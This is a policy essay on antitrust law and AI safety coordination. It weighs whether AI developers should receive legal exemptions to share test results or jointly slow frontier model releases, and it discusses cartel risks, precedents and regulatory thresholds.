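Developers already do some of what the first two rows describe. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, announced an information-sharing agreement that March. Antitrust law may still discourage cautious companies from going further. Lawfare argues that just the perception that enforcers might act can deter companies.

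A slowdown would face a harder problem because of a 1978 Supreme Court case. The National Society of Professional Engineers had stopped its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The court rejected this defence because it amounted to saying that competition itself was harmful.

A developer could probably defend a shared safety test by showing that it helps customers compare products. It would struggle to defend a slowdown by saying that competition leads to dangerous models, because that is very close to the engineers' argument. So a court might refuse to consider the strongest safety argument for a slowdown. This gives the companies a good reason to ask Congress for an exemption instead of relying on a defense in court.

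### Agency letters and earlier exemptions

Companies can ask the Justice Department about a plan before carrying it out. The department may reply with a business review letter, which states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan, and the FTC can give advisory opinions. Neither a letter nor an opinion prevents a state or a customer from suing, and a customer who wins can collect three times its losses. A letter would reassure developers that want to share test results, but it would offer little protection for a joint slowdown.

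In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a group of antitrust experts about an exemption (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *AI & Antitrust*, 2026). Most opposed one, and the most common view was that existing law could handle genuine safety cooperation but that agency guidance would help. One warned that industries have long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. The answers are anonymous and the Chamber gives no count, so they are better evidence of the arguments than of how many experts hold each view.

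Congress has created exemptions and partial protections before. A 1984 law requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason, and ventures that notify the antitrust agencies pay only actual damages instead of triple damages. A 2015 law protects companies that share information about cyber threats. Both laws cover cooperation that produces something, such as research or a warning.

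International airline alliances can receive a much broader immunity, which can let them coordinate fares and schedules. This immunity is closer to what the AI companies want. Justice Department official Kallay (2025) cited airline immunities as examples of the enormous effect government intervention can have on competition.

### Why no developer wants to slow down alone

The case for coordination is that each developer may prefer to race even if all would be better off going slowly. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma from game theory. Suppose two developers have the following annual profits, in billions of dollars, after subtracting their own expected accident costs.

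| | The rival slows down | The rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A developer that slows down earns | 7 | −1 |
| A developer that races earns | 10 | 4 |

Each developer earns more by racing, whatever its rival does. So both race and earn $4 billion each, although they would earn $7 billion each if both slowed down. The example leaves out harm to everyone else, which would make racing worse for society than it is for the developers.

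The incentive to race is probably strong in practice. Anthropic gets more than 80% of its revenue from models no more than six months old, so a company that stopped improving its models for a year could lose much of its business. A developer still has some freedom to hold back. Anthropic initially limited Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations without needing its rivals to do the same.

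Competition can also encourage safety, as the EU's antitrust chief suggests. A bank can leave a developer whose model leaks the bank's records, and if several companies supply AI, a fault in one model doesn't affect everyone. But competition encourages safety most effectively when customers themselves bear the harm. A bank has little commercial reason to leave a developer whose model might help a stranger build a weapon.

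### How a slowdown could work as a cartel

The table above could also describe two shops deciding whether to keep their prices high. Each gains by undercutting the other, but both would earn more if they agreed not to. The prisoner's dilemma explains why companies want an agreement, but it can't show whether the agreement would help anyone else.

A slowdown could be profitable for AI developers even if their models posed no danger. Suppose two developers each release a new model every six months, and each model costs $4 billion to train. If both agree to release only one a year, each saves $4 billion annually. Neither loses customers to the other, because both have slowed down. Customers wait longer for better models and pay the same price in the meantime.

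This matters more in AI than in many industries because developers of closed models mostly compete by offering a better model at the old price. An agreement on the pace of improvement would suppress their main form of competition, even if they never discussed prices.

There is a precedent for such an agreement causing harm. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced air pollution, and the carmakers settled the case. They were allegedly holding back technology that would have protected the public, whereas the AI companies say they want to hold back technology that could endanger it. The difference is important, but a court or regulator would have to check it, and much of the evidence would come from the companies.

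The effect on competition also depends on who has to slow down. In a post on X archived by The Code, Amodei appears to have written that Anthropic would prefer to limit the very best models without restricting companies that are catching up, and that this would hurt the leading developers commercially.

That is plausible for a short agreement. If a follower is six months behind and the leaders stop for six months, the follower can catch up, and the slowdown then fails unless it joins. An agreement that leaves out followers can therefore delay progress only by about the length of the leaders' head start, while one that includes everybody looks much more like a cartel. Including everybody is also harder because an American exemption can't oblige Chinese developers to take part.

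### Narrower exemptions

Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff had introduced a more limited bill on 23 July. It would let developers share information about threats and coordinate defences against defined security risks, according to *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). These risks include theft by foreign adversaries, AI help with building weapons, and loss of control over an AI system. The bill forbids price-fixing, boycotts and the division of markets. Its supporters include Google and Gail Slater, the former head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division.

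Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill. The Banks–Schiff bill probably wouldn't protect a general slowdown, though a developer might argue that a pause after a specific loss of control was a coordinated response to that incident.

Even this bill could affect competition. One of its main purposes is to stop foreign adversaries from distilling American models. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* points out that US companies are not working together to prevent this. But distillation also helps trailing developers catch up and keeps prices down. If the leading developers share lists of suspicious accounts, they could wrongly cut off a small American competitor from all their models at once. A quick appeal to an outside body would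 reduce that danger.

A slowdown would need stronger safeguards. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers a possible model. It protects companies from antitrust liability when they make voluntary agreements for national defence. The government must first approve the agreement, and the Attorney General must find that nothing less restrictive would achieve its purpose. The government can attend meetings, companies must keep records, and agreements expire. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used the law to coordinate medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic.

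A similar arrangement for AI could have four conditions:

- A public body sets the danger thresholds and decides when a model has crossed one, so that the companies can't declare an emergency whenever it would be profitable.
- Developers give their release plans and test results to that body and not to one another.
- Any developer can join on the same terms, and those that stay out keep their access to chips and cloud computing.
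- The protection ends after six months unless the public body publishes evidence for renewing it.

These conditions would make it harder for the companies to use a slowdown as cover for ordinary collusion. But the companies would still save the $4 billion in the example, so they would have a reason to exaggerate the danger when the agreement came up for renewal. The body would need its own technical staff, or it would have to rely on experts employed by the companies it supervised.

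If a government has the staff and legal powers to do all this, it could order a slowdown itself. That would bind developers that refused to join an agreement and would leave an elected government responsible for the decision. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the exemption request a ruse and proposes a way to structure safety talks until Washington provides real leadership. A supervised agreement is most useful if a danger appears before Congress has passed a law requiring a slowdown.

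### Whether safety rules keep out new developers

Ferguson also worried that safety regulation would protect established companies. Compliance is partly a fixed cost, so it takes a larger share of small firms' revenue. A cost of $5 million a year would take 1% of the revenue of a company with $500 million in sales, but all the revenue of a company with $5 million.

State laws deal with this through thresholds. California's SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A smaller company that trains a model with enough compute must still publish some information about it and report serious incidents, so the archived post isn't quite right that the law completely exempts smaller companies. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same $500 million figure, according to The Paypers.

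These thresholds remove most of the burden on start-ups, but they also let a company build a powerful model years before the full rules apply to it. Anthropic, for example, was already a leading developer in 2023, when its revenue was only $41 million. A threshold based on compute would close this safety gap and would rarely harm competition much, because a firm that spends $4 billion on training can afford $5 million for compliance.

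Delayed releases could cost developers more than paperwork. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. If this delayed a release by a full month, the developer could lose about one of the six months in which a model is most valuable. An established developer could keep selling its previous model while it waited, but a newcomer with a single model would have nothing to sell.

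Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei had proposed going further and making tests mandatory. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, predicted that a regulator would create long queues of models waiting for approval and handicap the United States against China (Fortune, 2026). Queues would be a problem if the regulator had too few staff. Letting a developer release its model after a fixed deadline, unless the regulator objected, would limit the delay.

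So far, the federal government's interventions have mostly restrained the leading AI companies. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. These actions gave competitors a brief opportunity, so they are poor evidence that safety controls protect incumbents.

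The lack of clear rules may favour large companies over time. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) describes case-by-case interventions that have created major uncertainty. Anthropic and OpenAI can afford to employ people who talk to officials every week. A start-up may have to guess what the government will allow, and its investors may want a higher return for that risk.

Rules that open-weight developers cannot follow would do the most damage to competition. A company can withdraw a closed model or block a dangerous user, but it can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* accuses Amodei of using safety concerns to restrict open models and protect incumbents. His motives are hard to establish, but the effect of such rules on competition doesn't depend on them.

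A law requiring every developer to be able to withdraw its model would ban open weights, because weights can't be recalled once released. Closed developers would then lose the competitors that do most to limit what they can charge for older abilities. If the law applied only to models that tests had shown to be unusually dangerous, most open-weight models could stay on the market.
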